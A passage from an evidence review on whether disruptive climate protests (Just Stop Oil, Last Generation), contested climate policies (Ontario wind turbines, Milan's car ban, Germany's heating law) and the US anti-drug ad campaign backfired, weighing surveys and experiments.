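Berglund and colleagues counted British print articles from March 2022 to March 2025 and found that Just Stop Oil received considerably more coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion, an older civil-disobedience group that had largely given up disruption. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held a London march with at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but newspapers still wrote more about Just Stop Oil that month.

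Most of this coverage was about disruption and crime. The *Daily Mail* ran more than 2,500 articles that mentioned the group, and about a third used the word "eco-zealots". Berglund and colleagues also coded 60 randomly chosen articles from April 2022 and June 2023. The great majority of the April 2022 articles quoted activists. By June 2023 that share had roughly halved, and more articles quoted members of the public and affected businesses, who were nearly always hostile. Sixty articles give only a rough figure, but coverage in the *Guardian*, a more sympathetic newspaper, changed similarly. It stated the group's demand clearly in 19 of 27 articles in April 2022 and in 2 of 34 in June 2023.

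In an online survey of 250 people in late July 2023, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people (7%) could describe its demand accurately. The sample was not representative, and the marking was strict. Saying that the group wanted to end all fossil fuel use immediately counted as wrong, though its name could easily give that impression. Many of those who had heard of the group but answered wrongly may therefore have known that the protests were about oil.

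The protests may still have drawn attention to oil and gas licences. The number of articles mentioning the licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, and it tended to rise and fall with coverage of the group. But party politics could also explain the increase. Labour's plan to ban new licences became public in late May, and on 31 July the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised at least 100 new ones, which would have drawn heavy coverage in August even without the protests.

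### The swing against a licence ban

Critics' best evidence comes from YouGov's polls on the licence ban. In May 2023 more people supported a ban than opposed it. By June the two sides were level, and by July opponents were ahead. On 31 July, in answer to a differently worded question, 42% said issuing new licences was right and 27% said it was wrong. By February 2025 supporters led again, by about as much as in May 2023.

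Berglund and colleagues blame the Conservative government's messaging for the swing, for three reasons. They argue that the protests could hardly have turned people against a demand that so few knew about. Conservative voters accounted for most of the change, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly towards a ban. Ministers could also argue, regardless of the protests, that North Sea oil and gas would make Britain less reliant on imports, particularly from Russia.

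Voters' ignorance of Just Stop Oil's demand is weak evidence that the group didn't turn them against the ban. Ministers were publicly linking the ban to the group, and a voter can dislike a policy because of its supposed supporters without knowing what they demand. The party pattern fits either explanation, because Conservative voters were the most likely both to listen to the government and to react against the group. Only 4% of them viewed it favourably, compared with 33% of Labour voters.

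The timing of the swing supports Berglund and colleagues better. By May 2023 Just Stop Oil had been protesting for more than a year, including the soup protest, and more people still supported the ban than opposed it. Opinion moved when the two main parties took opposite sides. By February 2025 it had moved back, although the group was still active. The Conservatives had lost office by then.

Earlier surveys also found no drop in support for the protesters' goals. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, commissioned YouGov to question about 2,000 people on each of three dates in spring 2022: before Just Stop Oil's first wave of protests, during it and after most of it. Afterwards, 56% opposed the protests and 18% supported them. But average support for the group's goals, including an end to new licences, went from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale, a change well within sampling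 error. The questions about these goals did not mention the group, so its name could not influence the answers.

The government's messaging is therefore the more likely cause of the swing, but the protests may have made that messaging more persuasive. Ministers used Just Stop Oil in their case for new licences, and the largest burst of protests at sporting and cultural events came in July 2023, as opinion was turning. Any such harm was temporary, and nobody has measured it.

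### Did the moderates gain?

Social Change Lab also looked for a radical flank effect. It knew in advance that Just Stop Oil would blockade the M25, the motorway around London, from 7 to 11 November 2022, and had YouGov survey the same people before and after. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that 1,741 people answered the first survey and 1,415 of them answered the second. Support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, a long-established, moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%.

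Climate Emergency Fund, which finances disruptive climate groups, presents this rise as evidence of the radical flank effect in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) and translates it into 2.02 million additional supporters. That figure overstates the evidence because, as Social Change Lab accepts, the overall increase could be explained by COP27, the United Nations climate summit held from 6 to 18 November.

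The better evidence is that support for Friends of the Earth and identification with it rose most among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most. For each extra point of awareness, support rose by 0.09 points (standard error 0.03) and identification by 0.14 (standard error 0.05). Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, from 2.71 to 2.92, which implies a gain in support of about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09), roughly a third of the total increase of 0.06. By that estimate, the blockade accounts for about one of the 3.3 percentage points, and the summit or something else accounts for the rest.

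Even that conclusion may be too strong, because people who heard more about the blockade may have been growing more interested in the environment anyway. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which could make the moderate one look better by comparison.

Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. The estimate was slightly negative, at −0.05 (standard error 0.04), and could easily be due to chance. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, support for climate policies tended to rise among those who already identified with Friends of the Earth and fall among those who did not. This polarisation was statistically clear only when Social Change Lab compared people who knew more about Just Stop Oil with people who knew less, and that difference may only mean that opponents of climate policy had noticed protesters they disliked.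 The pattern was weaker when Social Change Lab looked at how the same people changed over the fortnight (p = 0.14).

### What the experiments found

Before Just Stop Oil existed, *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reported six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. People supported a movement less when its members used more extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, and in five of the six experiments support for the cause itself also fell. The paper's explanation is that participants thought the tactics immoral, and so felt less connected to the activists and identified with them less. The dilemma is that the same tactics can put pressure on institutions and make a movement better known.

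Anyone who read these experiments in early 2022 would have expected Just Stop Oil to become unpopular and to lose support for its demand. Within three weeks, the spring surveys found that the group was unpopular, but they found no drop in support for its demand.

Willer and Feinberg also took part in the best-known test of the radical flank effect, *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). Each of its 2,772 participants was given descriptions of two groups from the same movement. The moderate group's description stayed the same, while the other group's tactics and agenda were each either moderate or radical. In the animal rights experiment, activists with radical tactics blocked traffic and poured animal blood on delivery trucks. These tactics lowered support for their own group from 3.94 to 2.99 on the researchers'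 scale but raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25. In the climate experiment, support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A radical agenda had little effect, so the tactics seem to have caused the gains.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may favour this result, because participants read about both groups within minutes. Other studies have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) found that a violent wing increased support for the moderates in a British campaign over university catering, but in an American campaign against fracking it only reduced support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, found no gain for moderates. According to Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, Chamberlain and Madsen's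 2025 review of the whole literature concludes that radical groups can raise or lower support for moderates, that many findings are positive, and that moderates are more likely to lose support when the radicals use violence. Just Stop Oil was disruptive but not violent towards people, so the review gives some reason to expect that moderate climate groups gained support.

Researchers disagree more about whether disruption damages the cause itself. The preprint reported that extreme tactics reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax, compared with a control group. Nylund and colleagues found the opposite tendency in two experiments, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Reading about the blockade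 reduced support for the activists in both experiments. In the British one, it also raised concern about climate change and intentions to act, and support for the wider cause did not fall. Joly, of the Freie Universität Berlin, ran a survey experiment on mass traffic obstruction and found no significant change in support for the activists' goals, although participants disliked the tactics.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Comparing a blockade with a peaceful rally does not show whether the blockade did worse than no protest, and people might never have read about the rally, since newspapers seldom report small peaceful protests. Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist, compared people who read a news article about a disruptive protest with people who read nothing. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), the articles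 covered a Danish motorway blockade and an interrupted snooker match in Britain. Readers were 10% to 19% more likely to name climate change as a major issue, and their concern about it did not change, but they were somewhat less favourable to the protesters' demands. Danes who read about a blockade against new motorways became more likely to support building them, a boomerang effect.

A larger trial by the same researcher and a colleague used real coverage, much of it about Just Stop Oil. As Vandeweerdt reports in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, they randomly sampled 100 articles from mainstream British news outlets, weighted towards those with more readers. They showed each article to about 26 people and compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing. Reading an article raised the share who named the environment among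 the country's top problems by 13%, from a baseline of 13%. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3%, from 47%, and the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5%, from 54%.

These results are preliminary, and the gain in policy support is uncertain because a simple comparison of two groups of this size has a margin of error of about four percentage points. But this experiment came closer than any other to what the public actually experienced, because its articles included whatever hostile newspapers had written. There was no sign that the coverage reduced support for climate policy. Readers did identify less as environmentalists, which is a bad sign for the movement, although some may have meant only that they were not like the people in the article.

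### Germany's Last Generation

The Last Generation began blocking roads in Germany in early 2022, and its members often glued themselves to the surface. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) counts 619 protests in 78 cities over two years, three quarters of them in 2023. Half of the protests with a known size involved ten people or fewer. After emergency services said that one blockade had delayed their response to an accident that killed a Berlin cyclist, the broadcaster ZDF polled more than 1,300 people. Of these, 83% said the protests had gone too far, Rachel More reported for Reuters. In another survey, reported in Logan's *Majority of Germans condemn the protest methods of climate activists*, 86% thought the group was damaging the public's view of the climate movement.

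German support for the climate movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in May 2023, with declines in every part of society, according to surveys by the research organisation More in Common Germany reported in Clean Energy Wire's *Support for climate movement halves as Germans reject street blockades*. The share who said that protests often went too far rose from about half to 85%. Only 8% sympathised with the street blockades.

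The blockades are a plausible cause of the 34-point fall, because it is far larger than anything in the experiments and respondents complained about actions that hit ordinary people in their daily lives. But support was unusually high in 2021, when floods killed more than 180 people in Germany and climate policy was prominent in the federal election. By May 2023 Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy bills, and the governing parties were fighting over a law to phase out gas and oil boilers. Respondents may also have understood the question differently. In 2021 "the climate movement" would have suggested the school strikes of Fridays for Future, and two years later it would have suggested people gluing themselves to roads. Some respondents may have been rejecting the Last Generation without changing their minds about other climate groups.

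Streyczek tried to isolate the effect of the protests by comparing people in the same city just before and just after a protest, then comparing that change with the change in cities without protests. After a protest, support for the Green Party was 1.3 percentage points higher and worry about climate change was 3.2 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study used only 29 isolated protests from 2022, and the true effect on Green support could be anywhere from about −5 to +7 points. The method also cannot detect harm that spread through national news, because that harm would have reached the comparison cities too.

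Earlier disruptive protests in Germany had not always harmed the climate cause. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, used 24,535 survey responses from 2016 to 2020 and found that concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher in the two weeks after a prominent protest. Concern rose by 1.6 points after confrontational protests and 1.0 after peaceful ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the confrontational protests targeted coal mines, power stations or threatened forests, whereas the Last Generation blocked commuters. The media researcher Hendrik Meyer suggested to Climate Matters that blocking cars in Germany may offend people's moral sense in the way that violence does elsewhere. Meyer's team also found that German media coverage of the Last Generation focused mainly on extremism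 and crime, while coverage of Fridays for Future more often discussed its goals.

Support for climate policy did not collapse when support for the movement did. In 2023, polls still placed climate action among Germans' top priorities. Support for climate policy has weakened since then, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Majority still favours ambitious climate protection but support is waning*, although 78% want more renewable electricity. The Last Generation gave up road blockades in January 2024, so it could have caused the later decline only if the effect of its protests outlasted them. War, migration and the economy were also taking up more of the public's attention during that decline.

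### New laws and long sentences

Besides losing popularity, protesters can go to prison. In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison for planning the M25 blockades of November 2022, which Social Change Lab studied. An appeal court shortened the sentences in March 2025, but the longest was still four years. Police statistics show that officers used Britain's new protest powers mainly against Just Stop Oil.

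However, the government had proposed much of this legislation before Just Stop Oil existed. The prosecutors used an offence from a 2022 law that the government had put to Parliament in March 2021. Ministers had also tried in late 2021 to ban protesters from attaching themselves to roads and objects, in response to Insulate Britain, an earlier road-blocking group. The House of Lords rejected the ban in January 2022, and the government passed it the following year. Public support for tougher rules also predated the group. In February 2022, 63% backed measures against tactics such as road-blocking. Britain would probably have most of these laws even if Just Stop Oil had never formed, but perhaps not if no such group had blocked roads.

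Just Stop Oil's clearest effect was on the rules for marches. In June 2023, while its members were walking slowly through London to hold up traffic, ministers lowered the level of disruption at which police could restrict a protest. The courts later ruled the change unlawful.

Just Stop Oil's unpopularity may also have made harsh punishment easier to defend. In the summer of 2023, only 29% of the public favoured prison for non-violent but disruptive protest such as blocking a road, and 39% favoured a minor punishment or none. In a 2024 survey about the jailed Just Stop Oil activists, a majority welcomed their sentences. Berglund and colleagues conclude that people support punishment more when asked about this group, although the two surveys used different questions and were a year apart.

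More reported that the Berlin cyclist's death led to calls in Germany for tougher punishment. In 2025 the University of Hamburg listed the climate movement's difficulties, including challenges to some organisations' charitable status and negative press coverage that focused on trials. A challenge to charitable status can hurt groups that never blocked a road. Polls on climate policy do not measure these effects, which can limit a movement's work for years after the public has forgotten the protests.

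### Which harms are shown

The last part of the four-part grid is climate policy. Once in government, Labour kept its ban on new licences, which counts against the claim that Just Stop Oil made policy on its demand worse. The Conservatives did weaken several climate commitments in 2023, but they had other reasons to, including a by-election that July which they narrowly won by campaigning against a charge on older, more polluting cars. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether either party would have taken a different position without the protests.

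| Kind of harm | Just Stop Oil | Last Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion on the demand | Not shown; the 2023 swing was temporary and the parties' dispute explains it better | Not shown |
| Public opinion on the movement | Disputed; a small gain for Friends of the Earth, but fewer people may see themselves as environmentalists | Probable, though the size of the group's share in the fall is unknown |
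| Policy on the demand | Not shown | Not shown |
| Repression | Shown in part; the group prompted some restrictions, but others were already planned | Possible; the blockades led to calls for tougher punishment |

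## When does a climate policy organise its own opponents?

A climate law can provoke opposition by costing people money. In 2018 the French government planned to raise its carbon tax on motor fuel, but it dropped the increase after protesters in yellow vests blocked roads across the country.

This kind of counter-mobilisation usually starts when a government proposes something that puts a visible cost on people who can recognise themselves as the losers. A party or an industry takes up their grievance and gives them a way to act on it. Newspapers cover the dispute, so politicians who had ignored the issue have to take a position. The losers then vote on it, or politicians change the law because they fear how the losers will vote.

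A climate policy can lose a government votes without changing anyone's opinion of the policy. Suppose 85% of voters favour it and 15% oppose it. If one in a hundred supporters switches to the government because of the policy, and one in ten opponents switches away, the government gains 0.85 points and loses 1.5, even though polls would still show 85% support for the policy.

Researchers disagree about what drives backlash against climate policy. Patterson, a political scientist at Utrecht University, thinks the central issue is legitimacy, meaning whether people accept the government's right to impose the policy. In their 2026 review, Patterson and colleagues found four explanations in the literature: reactionary politics, counter-mobilisation by people defending their interests, a struggle for emancipation, and ordinary political disagreement. They warn against explaining all backlash in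 the same way. The explanation matters in practice because compensation might satisfy people who are defending their interests but would do little for people who reject climate policy as such.

*Reactions to policy action* (Patterson, Anisimova and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a framework from the same group, traces backlash against carbon pricing in Canada, France and Mexico to a clash between the policy and its economic, cultural or practical setting. That is plausible, but such a clash is easier to find once the protests have started.

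### Wind turbines in Ontario

The best evidence that people who lose out from a climate policy vote on that grievance comes from Ontario, Canada's most populous province. In 2009 its Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act, which offered wind developers attractive long-term contracts and took away municipalities' power to refuse turbines. Dalton McGuinty, the premier, later explained that local control would have kept the industry out because "the local politics are just so difficult to manage". His government had expected resistance and removed the usual means of expressing it. More than 50 anti-wind groups formed, and both main opposition parties promised to scrap the scheme.

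Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, treated the law as a natural experiment. Developers built where the wind was strong and a landowner would sign, and communities had no say, so places with turbines should have been politically similar to places without them. Stokes mapped the projects onto 6,186 voting precincts in 26 rural and small-town districts and tracked the Liberal vote in the elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011. The Liberals lost 4 to 5 points more in precincts with a proposed turbine than elsewhere, and 8 to 10 points more in the 52 precincts with a working turbine. The loss was detectable up to 3 km away. A second method, which used wind strength to predict where developers would build, gave an estimated loss of about 8 points near proposed turbines.

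Voters mostly knew whom to blame. The federal Liberals, who had no power over the scheme, lost only 1 or 2 points near turbines.

Stokes estimates that the provincial Liberals lost about 6,050 votes because of the turbines, which may not have changed the result in any district. She could not measure how many votes the scheme had won in the cities. In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontarians had supported wind energy in their region. But the Liberals finished one seat short of a majority in 2011, newspapers blamed the turbines, and the government froze new wind projects in 2012. The government seems to have acted on a widely shared belief that the turbines had lost it seats, whether or not that was true.

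The opponents hurt the policy, but it probably did not backfire, because Ontario almost certainly has more wind power than it would have had without the Act. By 2011 the province had signed contracts for about 5,500 megawatts of wind power, equivalent to around ten coal plants. In 2018 a Conservative government cancelled more than 700 renewable energy contracts and repealed the Act, but the large wind farms already running stayed.

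### Milan's ban on polluting cars

Stokes compared places, so her study provides little evidence of what individual voters were thinking. A study in Milan provides more. In July 2018 the city's centre-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced that the most polluting vehicles would be banned from 72% of the city. The Lega, a right-wing populist party, collected signatures against the ban and attacked it as a burden on poorer residents.

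Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, surveyed 1,073 car owners in Milan in January 2021. The ban drew an arbitrary line, covering diesel cars built to the Euro 4 emission standard but sparing Euro 4 petrol cars and diesels built to the next standard, Euro 5. Comparing these groups let the researchers separate the ban's effect from any general difference between diesel and petrol drivers, or between owners of older and newer cars.

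Owners of banned cars reported a median loss of €3,750. They were about 13.5 percentage points more likely to have voted for the Lega in the European Parliament election of May 2019, in which 24.4% of the whole sample voted for the party. The size of the effect is uncertain, because 13.5 is an average of six estimates between 9 and 18 points, and the researchers' preferred estimate of 18 is compatible with anything from about 3 to 34. Respondents were also recalling a vote from 20 months earlier. But owners of banned cars had not been moving towards the Lega before the announcement, and the same comparison among owners of newer, permitted cars found no effect.

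These owners had not turned against environmentalism. They supported climate targets as much as other drivers did, and they were more likely to express interest in donating to a local clean-air association. They were also 36 points more likely to say that protecting the environment was a job for governments and big firms more than for citizens. A survey of environmental attitudes would have found no harm, so the kind of attitude research used to study protest can miss this sort of damage.

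Owners who received compensation from the city were no more likely to vote for the Lega than unaffected drivers were. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because owners had to apply for the money and some received it only after the election.

The ban did not clearly hurt the mayor either. His party lost no measurable support among owners of banned cars, and about half of the Lega's new voters came from small parties. The city had 34,302 Euro 4 diesels, so a 13.5-point shift among their owners comes to at most about 4,600 votes. Colantone and colleagues did not estimate the citywide effect, and some residents may have rewarded the mayor for cleaner air. Sala won re-election in the first round in 2021 with almost 58% of the vote.

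### Germany's heating law

Milan's ban affected about one car owner in six, whereas about three quarters of German households heat with gas or oil. The coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and liberals (FDP) that took office in 2021 agreed that heating systems installed from 2025 should use at least 65% renewable energy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the coalition brought the date forward to January 2024.

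The public warnings were about cost and practicality. When two ministries published a concept paper for comment in the summer of 2022, trade associations objected that there were too few heat pumps and installers for such a timetable. Officials could also see that most households would be affected, that subsidies for the switch were unsettled, and that a climate measure had set off road protests in France in 2018. But the plan had been public for more than a year without much controversy, which may have reassured them.

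On 28 February 2023 *Bild*, Germany's best-selling newspaper, reported on a leaked draft, calling it the "heating hammer". The draft let homeowners keep working boilers, and existing systems could burn fossil fuel until the end of 2044. But replacing one could be expensive. *The electoral impact of housing climate policy* (Kistinger, Kögel and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost for an average house at between €20,000 and €53,000, including insulation and similar work, based on a small sample of about 110 households. The government didn't publish its new subsidy rules until 29 December 2023, so for ten months after the leak homeowners knew that replacing a boiler could be expensive without knowing what help they would get.

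*Heating up the headlines* (Loschke, Braungardt and colleagues) covers 333 *Bild* articles about the law from January 2023 to March 2024. The word "hammer" occurred more than 250 times, and Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister, appeared on average more than twice per article. About 1,100 articles in other newspapers repeated the label. Das Progressive Zentrum's *Aufgeheizte Debatte* (2024) found that the press as a whole, not just the tabloids, judged every aspect of the law mostly negatively.

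Loschke and colleagues argue that *Bild*'s framing shaped the law itself. The order of events is consistent with this, but the FDP, which had supported the plan and then held it up for weeks, had its own reasons to resist. The opposition parties could also see without *Bild*'s help that the bill was unpopular. By May the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) had a leaflet against the "heating hammer" that ended with an invitation to join the party (AfD, 2023).

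In national polls, the AfD rose from about 15% at the time of the leak to about 20% in July, while the Greens slipped from about 17% to 14% or 15%. Reiner Haseloff, the conservative premier of Saxony-Anhalt, attributed the AfD's rise partly to the government's handling of the law (Wehrmann 2023, *Controversy over government's heating law fuels far-right AfD's success*). This can be only part of the explanation, because the AfD had already climbed from about 10% in mid-2022 and the Greens had been falling since that summer.

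Kistinger and colleagues tried to separate the law's effect on votes from that of the energy crisis. They scored each municipality's exposure to the law by multiplying three shares for every 100-metre square: owner-occupied homes, homes built before 1979, and homes heated with fossil fuel. A square with shares of 70%, 60% and 80% scores 0.34. They then looked at how votes had changed in Bavaria and Hesse, which held state elections in October 2023. The control was Lower Saxony, which had voted a year earlier, when voters had experienced the rise in energy prices but had not yet seen the draft law.

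In the most exposed municipalities, the conservatives gained 6.5 points and the far right 2.4, while the parties in the federal government lost 2.9. If those figures cover all the parties in each group, other parties must have lost about 6 points, so most of the conservatives' gain did not come from the governing parties. Because the figures are relative, they exclude any anger that was equally strong in every municipality and cannot give the law's total effect on either election.

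The effect seems to have been weaker by the federal election of February 2025. In *GEG-Novellierung*, Chlond and von Graevenitz (2025) found that the Greens and the SPD lost more votes in western municipalities with more fossil heating, but the link was rather weak and the Greens lost slightly less than the SPD. In the east, the centre parties' results did not vary significantly with heating. Chlond and von Graevenitz concluded that the heating law could not explain the Greens' losses.

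The opponents weakened the law more than they hurt the parties behind it. The version that parliament passed on 8 September 2023 applied the 65% rule from January 2024 only to new buildings in new development areas. Elsewhere, the rule would take effect with the municipal heating plans, due in 2026 or 2028 depending on the size of the town. The new version also greatly loosened the limits on wood and other biomass. Households were offered subsidies of 30% to 70% of the cost, up to €21,000.

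That same month the government cancelled stricter efficiency standards for new buildings. It had also turned against European Union plans for minimum standards in existing homes. Loschke and colleagues attribute both retreats to the heating dispute, though the building industry was also in a slump caused by high interest rates. In the 2025 campaign the conservatives promised to reverse the "heating law", according to the economic research institute ZEW (2025). They won, and in spring 2026 the government they lead announced plans to abandon the 65% rule.

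Many homeowners also rushed to buy the boilers the law was meant to phase out. Sales of gas boilers rose by about a third in 2023, to roughly 790,000, and sales of oil boilers about doubled, according to manufacturers. Heat pump sales rose by half too, and sales of all types slumped in 2024, so some buyers had only bought earlier than they otherwise would have. But a gas boiler lasts about 20 years, and some people who bought one in the rush would otherwise have chosen a heat pump later.

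Germany's heating law is more likely to have backfired than the Ontario or Milan policies, because its supporters lost other climate measures as well as the law's main rule. But this is still unproven, because without the law Germany would have kept the weak rules of 2020 and might not have had such generous subsidies, which have since helped to sell heat pumps.

### When opposition fades

Anisimova and Patterson (2025), in *Public responses to hard climate policies in OECD member countries*, used newspaper reports to classify the public reaction to 50 national packages of regulations, carbon prices and phase-outs in 21 rich countries between 2009 and 2022. They found that backlash was relatively rare and occurred mostly over carbon pricing, and mostly in the second half of the period. They advise politicians not to assume that the public will reject such policies.

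However, their sample covers policies only after a government has adopted them. It leaves out proposals that opponents defeated, and it would miss most of a fight like the German one, which peaked before the law passed. The 50 cases are therefore a better guide to whether a law will survive than to whether it is safe to propose one.

The same researchers' follow-up, *Unraveling the conditions for post-adoption contestation over hard climate policy*, compared 27 of these national policies to see which combinations of conditions went with strong opposition. The crucial conditions were how much the policy demanded of people and whether it was unfair. A government could check both in advance. But the study relied partly on interviews with 62 experts who already knew how each policy had turned out, and they may have been more likely to call a policy unfair if people had marched against it.

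Congestion charges, which drivers pay to enter a busy city, are the best-known example of a policy whose opposition faded. Most people in Stockholm opposed a charge before the city tried one from January to July 2006. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth, and that September a small majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. By 2011 about 70% supported it. The Social Democrats, whose government had imposed the trial, lost power in both the city and the country on the day of the referendum, but the parties that replaced them kept the charge. Edinburgh in 2005 and Greater Manchester in 2008 held referendums before trying a charge, and about three quarters or more of voters rejected it.

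Stockholm's drivers could feel the benefit of the congestion charge within weeks, and the city could have ended the charge. A homeowner cannot try a heat pump for seven months and then return it. Opposition is therefore more likely to fade when a policy has quick benefits and people can reverse it, though a handful of cities is weak evidence for a general rule.

Opposition can also return after a policy has survived an early challenge. British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008 and returned the money through other tax cuts. The main opposition party campaigned against it in 2009 and lost, and public support grew. *Self-reinforcing and self-undermining feedbacks in subnational climate policy implementation* (Hoffmann, 2020) cited the tax as a policy that had withstood political upheaval. Then the federal Conservatives made "axe the tax" their slogan against Canada's national carbon price,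 and in April 2025 both the national and the provincial charges on consumers ended. Most households had received more in rebates under the national scheme than they paid directly in tax, but many did not know it. A 2026 study of Australia and Canada, reported by Patterson's research project BACKLASH, found that a climate policy can build support and opposition at the same time, and that this mixture can gradually make the policy more or less stable than it seems.

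## Can testing before launch detect a campaign that will backfire?

Sponsors who worry about doing harm usually pre-test a campaign by trying its messages on a sample of people before launch, ideally with a control group that sees something unrelated. In the United States, researchers testing anti-drug advertisements found six that seemed to make drugs more tempting, and the national campaign of those years may have done slight harm. In Argentina, a leaflet against a presidential candidate won him votes, though it would have passed an ordinary pre-test.

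### Thirty anti-drug advertisements

Congress gave the Office of National Drug Control Policy more than $1.2 billion between 1998 and 2004 for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The campaign aimed to keep young people from starting to use drugs, especially marijuana and inhalants, and to persuade occasional users to stop.

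Fishbein, Hall-Jamieson and colleagues tested 30 anti-drug advertisements on 3,608 students in grades 5 to 12 (roughly ages 10 to 18) at ten schools (*Avoiding the Boomerang*, 2002). Five groups each watched a different set of six advertisements and filled in a questionnaire after each advertisement. One set covered the harm drugs do, two tried to build students' confidence in refusing drugs, and two focused on the harm done by heroin and methamphetamine. A control group watched a television programme about making videos.

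The questionnaire measured "perceived effectiveness". A companion study, *Evaluation of anti-drug public service announcements (PSAs)* (Fishbein, von Haeften and colleagues, 2000), calculated this as the average answer to four questions: whether the message was convincing, whether it would help keep the respondent's friends off the drug, whether it would make people their age who had never used drugs more or less likely to want to try the drug, and how confident it made the respondent feel about dealing with drugs.

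In the large test, students rated 16 advertisements as significantly more effective than the control programme and six as significantly less effective. The other eight did not differ significantly from it. Students who watched the six weak advertisements thought that they and their friends were more likely to try drugs than students who watched the control programme did. If none of the 30 advertisements had differed from the control, chance would be expected to produce fewer than one significantly bad result, so it is unlikely to explain all six. However, students watched six advertisements in a row, and they may have rated a weak one lower because they compared it with the others.

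The best-rated advertisements were about heroin and methamphetamine. The six worst were about marijuana or drugs in general, and used humour or a "just say no" style of message. Students gave higher ratings to advertisements they found realistic and learned from. Fishbein and colleagues recommended broadcasting only advertisements that beat a control programme.

That was a clear warning for a campaign mostly about marijuana, but it was not quite a test before launch. The companion study took place in July 1998, the same month the national campaign began. It used finished advertisements made by the Partnership for a Drug-Free America, the non-profit that also supplied the campaign. If the 30 advertisements also came from the Partnership's stock, some had probably been on television already. The journal article appeared only in February 2002, though officials may have seen the results earlier.

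The companion study also shows how little a small test can reveal. Its 147 usable participants were divided among three sets of anti-drug advertisements and a set about voting. On a four-point scale, a young man's account of how marijuana got him thrown out of his home scored 2.92, a cartoon of a character hitting himself on the head with a pot scored 2.82, and the voting advertisement scored 2.55. None of these differences was statistically significant.

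### What happened when the campaign ran

The research firm Westat and the Annenberg School for Communication evaluated the campaign for the government. Interviewers visited 8,117 young people aged 9 to 18 between late 1999 and mid-2001 and returned up to three times by June 2004 (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*, 2006). The interviewers played advertisements on a laptop and asked the young people which ones they remembered. In later rounds they sometimes included one that had never aired, to check for false memories. The campaign covered the whole country, which left no control group, so the evaluators compared young people who had seen more advertisements with those who had seen fewer, adjusting for other differences between them.

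Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths*, reported that most analyses showed no effect. However, greater exposure at one survey round predicted a weaker intention to avoid marijuana at the next (gamma = −0.07, 95% interval −0.13 to −0.01). This means that among pairs of young people who differed in both exposure and intention, the more exposed one had the weaker intention about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

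Exposure to the federal antidrug media campaign had no significant effect on whether young people in general started using marijuana. But according to the GAO report quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*, greater exposure was associated with more young people starting in one round of the evaluation, and with more girls and more children aged 12½ to 13 starting over the whole campaign. The evaluators, quoted by Drug War Facts, suggested a mechanism similar to the one in the Petrified Forest experiment. Young people who saw more advertisements tended to believe that more of their peers used marijuana, which may have made it seem more acceptable.

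Scheier and Grenard (2010) reanalysed the campaign's effects by modelling how drug use develops as adolescents grow older. Scheier, Grenard and Holtz (2011), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Above the Influence Advertising Campaign*, describe the effects in that reanalysis as "specious but positive". This casts doubt on the harm but is weak evidence that the campaign worked. Exposure wasn't randomly assigned, so the original association might also reflect an unmeasured difference between heavy and light viewers.

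A laboratory experiment avoided that problem. According to Reason's *Your Tax Dollars at Work*, researchers randomly assigned college freshmen to watch science programmes with either anti-marijuana or anti-tobacco advertisements. Those who saw the anti-marijuana advertisements had less negative attitudes to marijuana than those who saw the anti-tobacco ones. But the anti-tobacco advertisements may have put students off smoking anything, so the result doesn't prove that the anti-marijuana advertisements backfired.

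The campaign very probably failed to reduce marijuana use, and it may have slightly weakened resistance to it. *Practitioners' perspectives on unintended effects of illicit drug use prevention*, a 2024 Australian article, lists substantial increases in drug use among the possible harms of such advertising, but the American evaluation doesn't support a claim that strong.

### Testing every advertisement

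In 2002 John Walters, who ran the drug policy office, said the advertisements could work if they used messages tested in focus groups and aimed at older teenagers (Education Week, 2002). That October the office focused the campaign on the harm marijuana does and moved its main target from ages 11–14 to 14–16. It also required every television advertisement to be tested before national broadcast.

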